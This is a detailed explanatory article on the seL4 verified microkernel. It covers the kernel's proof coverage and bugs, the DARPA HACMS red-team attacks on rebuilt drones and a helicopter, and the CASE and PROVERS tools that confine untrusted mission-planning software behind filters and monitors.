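The first bug let a program crash the whole machine. A program could map a page of memory and a page table, then unmap the page table, which left it with a capability to a page that was no longer mapped. If it then asked the kernel for a cache operation on that page, the kernel faulted. Every earlier version had this bug on 32-bit Arm with virtualisation support off, which includes the configuration with the most complete proofs. The proofs did not catch it because they assume that cache operations cannot affect the kernel.

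Most components could not have carried out this attack, because Microkit and CAmkES, two toolkits for building seL4 systems, do not give their components the necessary capabilities. But any program with untyped memory could have created threads that had those capabilities, so a designer who gave an untrusted program its own untyped memory would have let it crash the whole machine.

The second defect involved PAR_EL1, a processor register that holds the result of an address lookup. The kernel did not save and restore it properly when switching between programs. With careful timing, an operating system in one virtual machine could overwrite the value another was about to read. The Foundation rated the defect as medium severity, with a limited compromise of integrity. Proofcraft had announced an integrity proof for 64-bit Arm in April 2025, more than a year before the fix, but that proof assumes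 the kernel switches registers correctly.

*seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) describes an older cache defect. The kernel cleared memory before reuse, but on some Arm chips the zeros did not reach main memory, so a program that mapped the page with caching turned off could still read the previous contents. The seL4 Foundation considered this hard to exploit, because systems with strict isolation should not reuse memory across security boundaries.

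None of these defects contradicts a theorem, but such defects can still crash a machine. The developers have since audited the unproved configurations, and the unproved code in proved configurations, for version 17.0.0. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation credits Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, with reporting some of the issues fixed in that release.

### Which versions have which proofs

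Each proof applies to a particular processor type and set of build options. The table combines *Verified Configurations* with Proofcraft's announcements up to August 2026. "No" means neither source lists a completed proof.

| Version of seL4 | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C | User-level initialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
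| 32-bit Arm with floating point | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 32-bit Arm with virtualisation | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm with virtualisation | Yes | Yes | Yes (August 2026) | No | Started |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except fastpath | Yes | Yes | Sources differ | No |
| 64-bit x86 without virtualisation | Yes, without fastpath | No | No | No | No |
| Real-time (MCS), 64-bit RISC-V | Yes (June 2026) | No | No | No | No |
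| Real-time (MCS), 64-bit Arm | In progress | No | No | No | No |
| Real-time (MCS), 32-bit Arm | Design only | No | No | No | No |
| Multicore, one shared kernel | No | No | No | No | No |
| Multicore, one kernel per core | In progress | No | No | No | No |

The sources differ on whether seL4's machine code is verified for 64-bit RISC-V. Trustworthy Systems says it is, but *Verified Configurations* lists machine-code verification only for 32-bit Arm.

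Proof coverage is best on Arm. Since version 14.0.0, every Arm board that seL4 supports has had a configuration with at least some proofs, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025). The Raspberry Pi 5, for example, is in the 64-bit Arm row. On RISC-V, the seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* lists a proof configuration for only one physical board, the HiFive Unleashed.

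The x86 row applies to most conventional servers. The proof covers only one core and excludes virtual machines and the IOMMU, but a server would usually need several cores and both of those features. The unproved parts have had serious bugs. In versions 13.0.0 to 15.0.0, a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it could together make the kernel jump to an address of their choice, and so run their own code in kernel mode. Another bug in x86 virtualisation, present from version 4.0.0 to 13.0.0, let a program with the right capabilities crash the kernel. Mathieu Mirmont of Neutrality found and fixed it. Neutrality is building a cloud-hosting platform on seL4 and plans to extend the proofs to suit it.

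### Real-time scheduling

On the standard kernel, a busy high-priority program can keep others from running. The MCS version (for "mixed-criticality systems") requires programs to have a capability to use processor time. An object called a scheduling context limits a thread to a budget of time. A server without its own budget can run on the time of whichever client calls it.

In the earlier example, a designer could use this to make the mail server M's work count against the hostile client H's budget.

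Proofcraft finished the functional correctness proof for MCS on 64-bit RISC-V in June 2026 and is now adapting it to 64-bit Arm. It describes MCS as the largest new feature in seL4, with changes throughout the kernel's code and interface. The proof work has found bugs, some of which the developers fixed in version 16.0.0. An earlier bug on Arm, fixed in 14.0.0, could leave a thread both blocked and in the queue of threads waiting for more time.

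Proofcraft has not announced an integrity or confidentiality proof for MCS. For now, a designer has to choose between a version with proved security properties and one with control over processor time.

### Multicore

The proofs cover a kernel that runs on one core and does one thing at a time. On a machine with several cores, two programs can make system calls at the same moment, and a proof has to consider how the kernel's work on one call might interfere with its work on the other. seL4 has a multicore version in which the cores share one kernel and use a lock to take turns in it, but this version has no proof.

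seL4's release notes include kinds of bug that functional correctness rules out in the verified versions. Version 13.0.0 fixed a null-pointer crash on multicore Arm systems with virtualisation, and a case in the MCS scheduler where the kernel used an object after freeing it. Version 16.0.0 fixed an x86 bug in which a thread could resume at the wrong instruction if another core interrupted it while it was waiting for the kernel's lock.

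The developers are trying to verify a simpler design, which they call a static multikernel. Each core runs its own copy of seL4. Each copy still does one thing at a time, so most of the existing proof should carry over. The team still has to show that the copies don't interfere with each other. Proofcraft is working on this with Kry10, which makes an operating system based on seL4, and with funding from Germany's Cyberagentur. Klein, Proofcraft's chief scientist, reported on progress in April 2026. Version 14.0.0 had already added a capability that lets a program on one core signal another core.

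The drawback is reduced flexibility. A capability in one kernel's tables isn't valid in another kernel, so programs on different cores have to communicate through shared memory and signals. The division of the machine between kernels is also fixed, which suits an embedded controller better than a server with a changing workload.

### The specification bug

In a March 2025 discussion of Heiser's introduction to seL4 on the forum Hacker News, one commenter claimed that a memory-corruption flaw had been found in the kernel despite the proofs. Others replied that the error was in the specification, which the code had followed. The first commenter described one change that fixed "register clobbering" in the code and another that corrected the specification. That description fits a pair of changes from August 2021.

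The bug affected PageGetAddress, a system call that gives a program the physical address of one of its pages. Drivers need such addresses to set up DMA. The kernel should reply with a one-word message containing the address. It put the address in the caller's registers and set the message length to one. But the function then returned an empty result, so the general code for completing system calls sent an empty reply, which set the length back to zero.

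Klein (2021) wrote in *aspec*, a change to the abstract specification, that the old text "correctly modeled the currently wrong behaviour in C". He corrected the specifications for 32-bit Arm with and without virtualisation, for RISC-V and for x86. Proved versions therefore had the bug. Version 13.0.0, in July 2024, was the first release with the corrected code, so version 12.1.0 and probably many earlier ones gave the wrong reply. The same fix covered eight other operations. The seL4 Foundation listed it under "Other Changes", not among the security-relevant ones.

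The kernel wrongly overwrote part of its reply to the program that made the call. There is no recorded effect on any other program's memory, so "memory corruption" is a misleading name for this bug. No theorem required the reply to have the right length, so the bug did not contradict the proofs. The integrity theorem still held because it lets a system call change the caller's own registers, and functional correctness held because the C code did what the specification described.

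One reply in the thread argued that the proof had succeeded because the code met its specification. The first commenter answered that a bridge that collapses has failed even if the builders followed the plans. That is a fair point for anyone who relied on the length field. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* likewise warns that the proved properties may not cover everything users expect of the kernel. Proving further properties exposes some specification errors, as the integrity work did, but only errors that violate those properties.

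The bug may have lasted so long because it visibly affected few programs. Version 14.0.0 fixed a similar error, in which an MCS call returned messages with content but a length of zero, and the Foundation judged that this was unlikely to visibly affect programs using seL4's standard library. The cache bug of 2026 was much more dangerous than either, although the specification bug was the one alleged to corrupt memory.

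### Checking that a product runs the proved kernel

A supplier can truthfully advertise a product as running on seL4 even if none of the proofs apply to it. Claims of verification may soon matter legally in Europe, where the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, applies in full from December 2027. June Andronick, who works for both Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, reports in a seL4 Summit abstract that the draft standard for operating systems now includes formal verification as a way to establish functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. She proposed those additions herself, and the standard is not final.

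A buyer should first ask for the exact kernel version, processor and configuration file. The source code includes a file for each proved configuration, with a name ending in "_verified", and *Verified Configurations* lists the properties proved for each. Changing a build option can produce a kernel that the proofs don't cover. Until version 16.0.0, even the default settings of two Arm virtualisation options differed from those used in the proofs.

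The buyer can then build the kernel from the public source with that file. The build produces kernel_all_pp.c, the complete C source after the build options have taken effect, and kernel.elf, the compiled kernel. The proofs start from kernel_all_pp.c, so comparing it with the supplier's copy will reveal any change to the proved code. The buyer can also rerun the proofs. According to *seL4 L4.verified*, the guide to the proof files, most need no more than 4 GB of memory, and those about the C code need about 16 GB.

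Even if the source code matches, the compiled kernel may not. On 32-bit Arm, the buyer can run the machine-code check on the supplier's kernel.elf if the supplier used compiler settings the check supports. On 64-bit Arm and x86, the practical alternative is to compile the same source with the same compiler and compare the result with the supplier's file byte for byte. If they match, the supplier has not altered the kernel, but the buyer still has to trust the compiler.

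The device also has to load that file when it starts. A boot process that rejects any kernel without the right digital signature can ensure this, but the seL4 proofs don't cover that process. Finally, the buyer needs to know which devices can use DMA, which programs control them, whether an IOMMU restricts them, and which programs hold untyped memory. A capDL description shows which programs control the devices and which hold untyped memory, but only if the supplier wrote one and used it to set up the product.

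## The DARPA HACMS helicopter and its red team

The best-known attacks on complete systems that use seL4 took place in a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Between 2012 and 2017, contractors rebuilt the software of a small drone and a full-size helicopter, and professional hackers spent weeks trying to break in. The hackers defeated the original software but not the rebuilt versions. Writers on AI risk have since cited this result in favour of verified kernels. But seL4 was only one of several changes to the aircraft, and the versions that flew did not have all of seL4's proofs.

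### From CRASH to HACMS

DARPA had already funded more radical redesigns. Its CRASH program (Clean-Slate Design of Resilient, Adaptive, Secure Hosts) began in 2010 and let researchers redesign hardware and software together, without having to stay compatible with existing machines. Researchers on one CRASH project, SAFE, designed a processor that labeled every word of memory and checked the labels against security rules at each instruction. High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) followed in 2012. Its researchers concentrated on software, using commercial processors that they assumed worked correctly. In its program description, *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems*, DARPA still called for a clean-slate approach, with tools that would generate code from formal specifications.

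Kathleen Fisher started the program, and John Launchbury and Raymond Richards also managed it. In *The HACMS program* (2017), they write that two existing pieces of verified software, seL4 and the CompCert compiler, were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund it. Vehicle security seemed urgent, they explain, because in 2011 researchers had found four ways to replace all the software in a car without touching it. One of these took an average of 128 phone calls to the car.

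The program assumed that attackers could not physically reach a vehicle but knew everything about it, including the source code. It focused on remote attacks because an attacker can launch them against many vehicles at once. Researchers developed their tools on open vehicles that anyone in the program could study, and engineers with access to restricted vehicles then applied the tools to those. The Air Team's open vehicle was a quadcopter, and its restricted one was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. CSIRO's *Starting 2017 off strong* reports four platforms in the seL4 group's HACMS work, and the slides *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) show autonomous trucks and a robot called GVR-Bot alongside the two aircraft.

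The Air Team's final report, Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), covers August 2012 to April 2017. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, worked with the University of Minnesota on tools for analysing designs. The software company Galois created programming languages, Data61 (then the home of the seL4 group) supplied the operating systems, and Boeing adapted the helicopter. The program had three 18-month phases, and at the end of each the researchers had to hand over working vehicles for attack. DARPA later continued this work in its CASE and PROVERS programs.

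### The quadcopter

The quadcopter started as an ArduCopter, a hobby drone with one large program, no real-time operating system and no security. In Phase 1 the team moved it to a slightly more powerful processor and rewrote much of its software in Ivory, a new language from Galois that compiles to C and excludes common memory errors. This version ran on eChronos rather than seL4. eChronos is a small operating system for microcontrollers that lack hardware to separate programs from each other.

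seL4 arrived in Phase 2, when the team added a second computer so that the drone would resemble the helicopter. The original computer became the flight computer, which reads the sensors and controls the motors. The new mission computer ran seL4 and handled the radio, the encryption and a camera. The team deliberately included a complete Linux system with unverified camera software, because real vehicles nearly always contain old code that nobody can afford to replace.

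On the final version of the mission computer, a command from the ground passed through a chain of separate components. A radio driver received the message, a decryption component checked that it was authentic, and a server component determined how to handle it. Two more components then sent it over an internal data bus to the flight computer. Linux ran in a virtual machine with the camera and the Wi-Fi link, and it could communicate only with the server. The design allowed Linux to send the rest of the system only the outlines of coloured objects detected by the camera.

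Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, list four properties that this layout had to enforce:

- The flight computer receives only authenticated commands from the ground station.
- The encryption keys do not leak.
- No other messages reach the flight computer.
- The camera software cannot influence how the vehicle flies.

The argument uses a simplified design in which one component does all the encryption and checking. Only that component can access the keys, and only it connects to the data bus driver. Linux can send it messages but cannot read its memory. If seL4 enforces these connections, all four properties depend on one small component behaving correctly, whatever Linux does.

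Engineers described the components and connections in a design language called AADL, and a tool called Trusted Build converted the description into input for CAmkES. CAmkES then generated the communication code and a capDL description of every capability, so the engineers did not have to assign capabilities by hand. The team wrote the encryption, decryption and server components in Ivory, but the drivers and the code that manages the virtual machine were handwritten C.

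### Little Bird before and after

The Unmanned Little Bird is a 32-foot, 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself but usually carries a safety pilot, who can override the computers. It has a flight computer and a mission computer, which originally ran about 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux. Boeing had to replace the mission computer's Pentium processor with an Intel Core i7 because seL4 needed hardware support for virtual machines.

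| Part | Before HACMS | Final version, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control on the mission computer | Part of one large program on Linux | Rewritten, mostly in Ivory, on seL4 |
| Camera control | Part of the same program | Old code in a Linux virtual machine on seL4 |
| Data recorder | Old code on the same Linux system | Old code in a second Linux virtual machine on seL4 |
| Checks on ground commands | No separate authentication component | New authentication component, and another that checks what each ground station may do |
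| Limits on where the aircraft flies | None | A rectangular geo-fence |
| Flight computer | C code without a full operating system | VxWorks, a commercial operating system, with part of the code rewritten in Ivory |

Boeing made these changes in stages. In Phase 1 it put the whole Linux system into one virtual machine on seL4. Klein and colleagues (2018) point out that this step adds no security by itself. An attacker inside the virtual machine would still control everything in it. Security improved in Phase 2, when Boeing split the program into parts that did not rely on each other for security and rewrote the critical ones. Launchbury called this a "seismic security retrofit", by analogy with strengthening an old building against earthquakes. Boeing's engineers did most of the work, with a lot of help from the researchers.

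The most safety-critical code never ran on seL4. The flight computer used a PowerPC processor, which seL4 does not support, so it stayed on VxWorks. Boeing rewrote the code that steers between waypoints and the code that handles input and output, since an attacker would have to go through one of them. The inner control loop, which keeps the helicopter stable, remained old C code. seL4 protected it only indirectly, by controlling which programs on the mission computer could send it messages.

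Fisher and colleagues say the helicopter has a new component that detects when the aircraft is on the ground, and that seL4 protects this component from tampering. Rockwell Collins's account differs, placing the component on the flight computer, where it runs under VxWorks. Boeing tested the component only in simulation, because an error near the ground could have led to the loss of the aircraft.

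### Four years of attacks

DARPA hired professional penetration testers, who attack systems with their owners' permission, as the program's "Red Team". Fisher and colleagues do not name the firm or give the size of the team. Before the researchers changed anything, the Red Team had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and it found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. The team connected to the quadcopter in flight, instructed it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. In 2013, the team gained enough access to Little Bird that it could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

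At the end of Phase 1, the Red Team had another six weeks to disrupt the rebuilt quadcopter by radio, again with access to all the code and documents. It found no way in, a result in which seL4 played no part. The Air Team had proved that the drone was memory safe, that it would drop any message that was malformed or not authenticated, and that its motor controller would eventually act on any valid message it received. A DARPA expert said the drone was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

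In Phase 2, a harder test, the Red Team again tried to break in remotely, but it also received root access (full administrator rights) to Linux on the mission computer. This let it run any code there, as if it had already broken into the camera software, and try to get further. After six weeks it had not broken into either aircraft remotely, escaped from Linux or disrupted either aircraft's operation. It also attacked the quadcopter from inside Linux during a flight, which destroyed the camera software, but the drone flew on normally.

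Little Bird flew with the Phase 2 software on 24 July 2015, 18 months earlier than planned. The flight tested whether the helicopter still handled properly, and the safety pilot noticed no difference.

The Red Team attacked Little Bird in flight on 9 February 2017, in a planned demonstration with a pilot on board. The team had built a small computer that posed as a USB keyboard, to imitate a device that a maintenance worker might plug into the data recorder. Its virus repeatedly sent the camera commands to fold away. This worked against the old software, but on the new version the virus could not get out of the data recorder's virtual machine.

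Boeing wrote the second attack itself, to imitate a camera that had arrived with malicious software. The helicopter has a mode in which it circles the point the camera is aimed at. Boeing changed the camera software to report a point on a mountain just outside the geo-fence. The geo-fence component continuously checked the helicopter's position and speed and made the helicopter stop and hover before it crossed the boundary.

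Klein and colleagues (2018) say the Red Team had root access to Little Bird's camera virtual machine during the in-flight attack. But according to Rockwell Collins's much more detailed account of the flight, the camera attack was Boeing's own modified code. Klein and colleagues may have combined the February flight with the Phase 2 tests, in which the Red Team did have root access.

Another demonstration, in April 2017, used the quadcopter. The attackers entered Linux over Wi-Fi. On a version with a known flaw, they reached memory outside the virtual machine, replaced the encryption keys and landed the drone in "hostile territory". On the secure version they saw only blank memory. They then started a fork bomb, a program that copies itself until the system runs out of resources. Linux crashed, but the operator kept control of the drone and restarted Linux within seconds.

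When Rockwell Collins wrote its final report, the Red Team was still evaluating the final aircraft and had not found "any significant exploitable vulnerability" in the parts that HACMS protected.

### How much seL4 contributed

| Attack | What stopped it | What seL4 did |
|---|---|---|
| Radio attacks on the Phase 1 quadcopter | Authentication and memory-safe code | Nothing, because this version did not run it |
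| Reading the quadcopter's keys from inside Linux | Linux had no access to that memory | Enforced the boundary |
| Fork bomb on the quadcopter | Critical components kept their processor time | Controlled the scheduling |
| USB virus on Little Bird | The data recorder had its own virtual machine | Enforced the boundary |
| False camera target on Little Bird | The geo-fence | Kept the camera software from tampering with the geo-fence |

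Isolation alone could not handle the false camera target. The camera software was supposed to report where the camera was pointing, so it had a legitimate channel to the rest of the system. seL4 could prevent it from using any other channel but could not detect that the reported position was false. Boeing needed a separate component to check positions against the area where the helicopter was allowed to go, and even that component would not have rejected a false target inside that area.

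For the attacks that seL4 did contain, the layout and the kernel were both necessary. If Boeing had left everything in one virtual machine, even a perfect kernel would not have protected the flight controls from the camera software. A good layout would also have been useless on a kernel that let Linux write to other components' memory.

The proof's contribution is harder to determine. An unverified kernel with no exploitable bugs would have produced the same results, and nobody gave the Red Team the same design on an ordinary hypervisor for comparison. The April demonstration included an insecure version, but its makers knew about the flaw and built the attack around it. The demonstration therefore shows what happens when isolation fails, but not how often it would fail on an unverified system.

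The best reason to value the proof is that it covers attacks the Red Team never thought of. This only helps if the proof applies to the kernel in question, and on both aircraft it applied only in part:

- **Little Bird.** The 64-bit Intel proof was incomplete when the project ended. The team had shown that the detailed design matched the specification, but the step from the design to the C code still had open assumptions. The proof that exists today excludes virtual machines, which Little Bird depended on.
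- **The quadcopter.** The team proved functional correctness for 32-bit Arm with virtual machines, but did not extend the integrity theorem to it. In Phase 3 it also added real-time features to the kernel that the proofs did not yet cover.
- **Direct memory access.** The team wrote specifications for the hardware that restricts devices' access to memory, but left it out of the proofs on both processors.
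- **Timing.** The team calculated that no kernel operation would take longer than 1 millisecond on an ARM11 processor. Arm had stopped publishing the details needed to repeat this for newer designs, so the limit might not hold on the chips in the aircraft.

Neither aircraft ran a version of seL4 with a completed integrity proof, so the Red Team's failure to escape from Linux does not demonstrate the integrity theorem. The theorem did inform the design, and much of the code was the same as in the proved versions. That is weaker than a proof, but it is a good reason to expect fewer bugs.

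### Gaps above the kernel

The proofs about connections between components also had gaps. CAmkES can generate proofs that its communication code is correct, but they assume that the program at the other end is not malicious. Rockwell Collins says that they do not apply to messages from an untrusted program such as a Linux virtual machine, where the receiver needs extra checks. The Red Team was attacking from such a program. The proofs also covered only one kind of connection, and the proof of the program that hands out capabilities at start-up applied to a model of that program, not to its code.

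The argument that the whole vehicle was secure remained informal. AGREE, one of the team's analysis tools, could check properties of the design, such as whether Little Bird accepts navigation commands only from a ground station with the right level of control. But these checks relied on the assumptions that threads never interrupt each other and that components encode and decode messages correctly. Klein and colleagues (2018) thought that a complete proof of the system was feasible but needed more work. They also expected their approach to be less useful where security depends on many or large trusted components.

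Boeing chose Ivory partly to avoid buffer overflows, but there was also no proof that Ivory's compiler always produces memory-safe code. On Little Bird, a function from the compiler cleared 300 bytes of a buffer that Trusted Build had made only 67 bytes long. The overflow wrote more than 200 zeros past the end of the buffer, including over the address the program needed to return to. The program crashed, and the engineers found the mistake.

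Drivers caused the most trouble. During Phase 2, a driver on the quadcopter failed to clear an interrupt properly, so the interrupt kept recurring and eventually made the drone fail, though only under heavy load. The team fixed it two weeks before the demonstration, after at least a month of one person's work. Other drivers kept time incorrectly, with one off by 33%. None of these faults was in seL4, but a faulty driver can crash a vehicle with or without an attacker.

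### What six weeks of failure can show

The comparison with the original vehicles is the strongest evidence that HACMS worked. The red team broke into every original platform within six weeks, but could not break into the rebuilt aircraft in the same amount of time, even with full access to the source code and, in Phase 2, root access to part of the system. Most real attackers would start with much less access. The rebuilt aircraft were therefore very likely much harder to attack than the originals.

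It does not show how much harder. Someone who opens a cheap lock in a minute and gives up on a better one after six weeks has not learned whether the better lock would take seven weeks or ten years. The number of tests was also small. Take the Phase 1 quadcopter, the Phase 2 quadcopter and the Phase 2 helicopter as three independent tests, each with the same probability p that the attackers succeed. The probability that they fail all three times is

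(1 − p)³.

If the Red Team's chance of success in each test were 63%, it would still fail all three about 5% of the time. By the usual statistical standard, three failures therefore cannot rule out that a similar team would succeed more often than not. The evidence is slightly weaker still because the tests were not independent, since the same program's Red Team attacked related software each time. The reasons to expect a much lower chance of success come from the proofs and the design, not from the tests.

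The crash bug that Mirmont found in seL4's x86 virtualisation code shows why this matters. The bug was in the type of code that isolated Linux on the helicopter, and it remained in public source code for years. It is unclear whether Little Bird's version contained the bug or whether the Red Team could have reached it.

The tests also left out several kinds of attack. The Red Team could not tamper with the hardware or, apart from the USB demonstration, rely on physical access. Radio jamming and flooding the radio link were out of scope. The analysis of the quadcopter assumed that nobody could break the encryption. seL4's proofs did not cover leaks through timing, and HACMS as a whole assumed that processors had no flaws.

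An attacker who took over the ground station could send properly authenticated commands without breaking any of these protections. The aircraft would obey those commands anywhere inside the geo-fence.

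## DARPA's CASE and PROVERS programs: fitting untrusted autonomy into a verified system

Boeing's engineers secured the HACMS helicopter with a lot of help from the researchers who had built the tools, and most companies cannot count on such help. Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale*, write that aerospace engineers usually work from checklists and often discover security flaws only in late penetration tests or after the product is in use. DARPA funded two further programs to change this. Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE) automated much of the HACMS method, and PROVERS, which is still running, aims to make it part of ordinary work at defence companies. Engineers in both programs confine the complex software that plans an aircraft's mission and check what it sends, rather than trying to verify the software itself.

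### The CASE tools

Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, led one of the CASE teams. Collins Aerospace (2022) gives the aim as making the HACMS approach "repeatable, scalable, more incremental". Its toolset, BriefCASE, starts from a model of the system in AADL, the design language from HACMS. Two analysis tools search the model for weaknesses and suggest security requirements. The engineer accepts each requirement or records a reason for leaving it out, and then chooses from a library of automatic changes to the model:

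- A filter blocks messages that do not fit a given specification.
- A monitor raises an alert when a stated condition fails, and a switch can then block messages.
- An attestation component checks whether software on another computer is trustworthy.
- A virtual machine isolates old software.
- A pair of proxies opens encrypted web traffic so that other components can inspect it.

Each component in the model can have a contract, which consists of assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. AGREE, the analysis tool from HACMS, checks that the contracts fit together. If component X sends its output to component Y, X's guarantee must imply Y's assumption. For a system with assumption A, guarantee G and components that guarantee G₁ to Gₙ, AGREE also tries to prove

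A ∧ G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ ⟹ G.

This is much easier than analysing all the code at once, but it assumes that every component meets its guarantee. For the new filters and monitors, another tool, SPLAT, generates CakeML code from the contract and proves that the two agree. The CakeML compiler has itself been proved correct, so the proof extends to the machine code. CakeML programs occasionally pause to reclaim memory, and Cofer and colleagues warn that this could matter where timing must be strictly predictable.

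### An aircraft with an untrusted planner

Cofer and colleagues demonstrate the tools on a surveillance drone. In the original design, the drone's mission computer ran four software components: a radio driver, a planner, a waypoint manager and a link to the separate flight computer. The planner was existing Linux software that received a task from the ground station and produced a full flight plan. The waypoint manager passed the next few points of that plan to the flight computer.

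The analysis tools identified the ground station and the planner as the main sources of attack, which led to seven new requirements. The engineers moved the planner, unmodified, into a Linux virtual machine on seL4. They put three filters on the messages going into it and one on the flight plans coming out. They also added a geofence monitor, which checks whether a plan enters a forbidden zone or leaves a permitted one, and a response monitor, which checks whether the planner responds. seL4's domain scheduler gives each component fixed time slots, so the planner cannot take processor time from the others.

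Attestation protects the aircraft against a hijacked ground station, a threat that HACMS did not address. The aircraft sends the ground station a request containing a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer. A program on the ground station's Linux system measures the control software. That program could be compromised too, so a separate component running on seL4, outside Linux, measures both it and the Linux kernel. The aircraft checks the signed results and accepts commands only from ground stations that pass. Attestation does not protect against a malicious operator who uses the correct software, and a ground station hijacked after it passes a check remains trusted until the next one.

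Cofer and colleagues report that the finished system resisted "a variety of cyber attacks", but they do not list the attacks or give a success rate. They call its kernel fully verified, but the drone, like the HACMS quadcopter, needed the 32-bit Arm version that supports virtual machines, and that version has no integrity proof.

### What filters and monitors miss

As with Little Bird's false camera target, isolation does not stop a compromised radio driver from sending the planner harmful messages over its permitted channel. Hardin, Slind and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Verified Architectural Components for Critical Systems*, built a filter for this channel. In their example, a location is well formed if

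−90 ≤ latitude ≤ 90, −180 ≤ longitude ≤ 180 and 0 ≤ altitude ≤ 15,000.

The tools turn this condition into a regular expression R, which is a pattern that describes a set of strings. Let wf(r) mean that location r is well formed, and let L(R) be the set of strings that match R. The proof assistant HOL4 then proves

wf(r) ⟺ encode(r) ∈ L(R) for every r.

The filter therefore blocks every location outside the limits and lets through every location inside them. Hardin and colleagues also proved that it never crashes or gets stuck on a message, as long as seL4 keeps running it. Their normal build runs the verified compiler outside the proof assistant because that takes seconds instead of hours, although running it inside gives stronger evidence.

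This filter rejects a latitude of 95, but it accepts valid coordinates in hostile territory, where Hardin and colleagues say an attacker might direct the drone. Regular expressions also cannot handle formats such as JSON, or messages in which the validity of one field depends on the value of another.

The geofence monitor covers some of what the filter misses, because it checks where a plan leads. Suppose an attacker controls the planner completely:

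| What the planner does | What responds |
|---|---|
| Tries to read another component's memory | seL4 denies access |
| Sends a garbled flight plan | The output filter blocks it |
| Sends a valid plan through a forbidden zone | The geofence monitor raises an alert |
| Stops answering | The response monitor raises an alert |
| Sends a valid plan, on time and inside the permitted zone, that avoids the area it should photograph | Nothing |

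Catching the last case would require a definition of a good surveillance route, and checking a plan against that definition might take much of the planner's complexity. Filters and monitors work best where a short rule separates acceptable from unacceptable outputs. They limit the damage from bad planning without improving the planning itself.

### From the model to the kernel

A filter is useless if messages can bypass it. BriefCASE records the argument for each filter in an assurance case, a structured set of claims with evidence for each. The claims are that the code meets its contract, that the filter is still connected in the right place, that no other path bypasses it, and that its contract serves the intended purpose. The assurance case is part of the model, so if an engineer adds a connection that bypasses the filter, the tool can report that the third claim no longer holds.

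HAMR, a code generator developed under Kansas State University's lead, then turns the model into a running system. It writes the communication code and a configuration for CAmkES, the seL4 toolkit that HACMS also used. An automatic prover checks that the configuration contains every connection in the model and no others. A similar tool generated the configuration in HACMS, but CASE added this check and the automatic changes to the model.

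### A trial with ordinary engineers

CASE's largest test used the cockpit electronics of the CH-47F, a military transport helicopter. Collins engineers who normally worked on that product but had no experience with formal methods did most of the work. They connected wireless tablets that show pilots and soldiers the positions of nearby aircraft. To protect the cockpit network, they put a gateway on seL4 with filters, monitors and attestation of the tablets. They also wrote monitors that check for faked aircraft signals by looking for inconsistent positions and speeds.

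The engineers finished on time and within budget, which is good evidence that people outside the research team can use the tools. However, the researchers helped them write contracts, and the engineers had to write the proxy and network adapter code by hand because the tools could not generate it. The complex monitors also needed more processing time than expected.

The trial took place in a laboratory, and Cofer and colleagues report no attack results from it and no comparison with a team using ordinary methods. Nobody had yet extended the seL4 proofs to the processor boards, so the layout relied on a kernel without a completed proof, as it had on the HACMS aircraft. Cofer and colleagues expected only minor differences from proved versions.

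### PROVERS and INSPECTA

PROVERS stands for Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems. By May 2024, Collins was presenting INSPECTA, its project within the program. *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* (Cofer, 2024) gives the program's aim as enabling "traditional software developers" to produce and maintain high-assurance systems. The tools are meant to run inside a company's normal process for building and testing software, so that engineers repeat the checks whenever the code changes.

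Hatcliff, Robby and colleagues (2025), in *Model-based Development for seL4 Microkit/Rust with Integrated Formal Methods using HAMR*, describe the new version of the tool chain. Engineers can now write the model in SysML v2, a more widely used design language, and the components in Rust, which prevents most memory errors. They write contracts in a language called GUMBO. One of the examples is an incubator for newborn babies, with about 40 requirements. A requirement for its heater becomes

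mode = Normal ∧ current temperature < lower limit ⟹ heater = On.

HAMR copies this contract into the outline of a Rust program. The engineer fills in the code, and the tool Verus tries to prove that the result meets the contract for all inputs. HAMR also generates tests that run the component on random values and check the results against the same contract.

Some links in the chain are still unproved. Verus checks the engineer's Rust code, but not the generated C code that connects it to seL4. Hatcliff and colleagues have written more than 150 pages of formal theory about how modelled systems should run, but rely on manual inspection to connect it to the code generator. They also report that DornerWorks, a company that builds systems on seL4, found a tenfold reduction in development time, but do not explain how it measured this.

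PROVERS also funds work on the kernel and the software around it. Proofcraft is adapting the proof of the real-time MCS kernel to 64-bit Arm and working to automate proofs for new processor boards, which the CH-47F team lacked. Trustworthy Systems is developing LionsOS, an operating system on top of seL4, and a repeatable process for verifying its components.

Verification work now also covers drivers, which caused so much trouble in HACMS. CN, a tool for verifying C code, matured considerably during PROVERS, and Galois has used it to verify an existing network driver for a deployed system. Michal Podhradsky of Galois writes in a seL4 Summit abstract that his team worked out the device's behaviour from its datasheet. According to another abstract for the same event, datasheets are often wrong or incomplete, so a driver can meet a specification based on one and still fail on the real device.

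The program's restricted test platform, RapidEdge, runs much more ambitious autonomy software than the CASE drone did. An operator sets a goal and preferences, and the software coordinates several aircraft and steers each one. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports that this software ran unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4 and completed a simulated surveillance mission with several drones. RapidEdge needs several processor cores, but seL4's support for them was unfinished, so two RapidEdge applications ran elsewhere in the simulation.

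Cofer lists strong isolation among the benefits, but this first step resembles Boeing's in HACMS, when Boeing put all its old software into one virtual machine. RapidEdge's virtual machine protects other components from it, but RapidEdge still steers the aircraft. The firewall and behaviour monitor that would check its messages were still only planned in September 2025.

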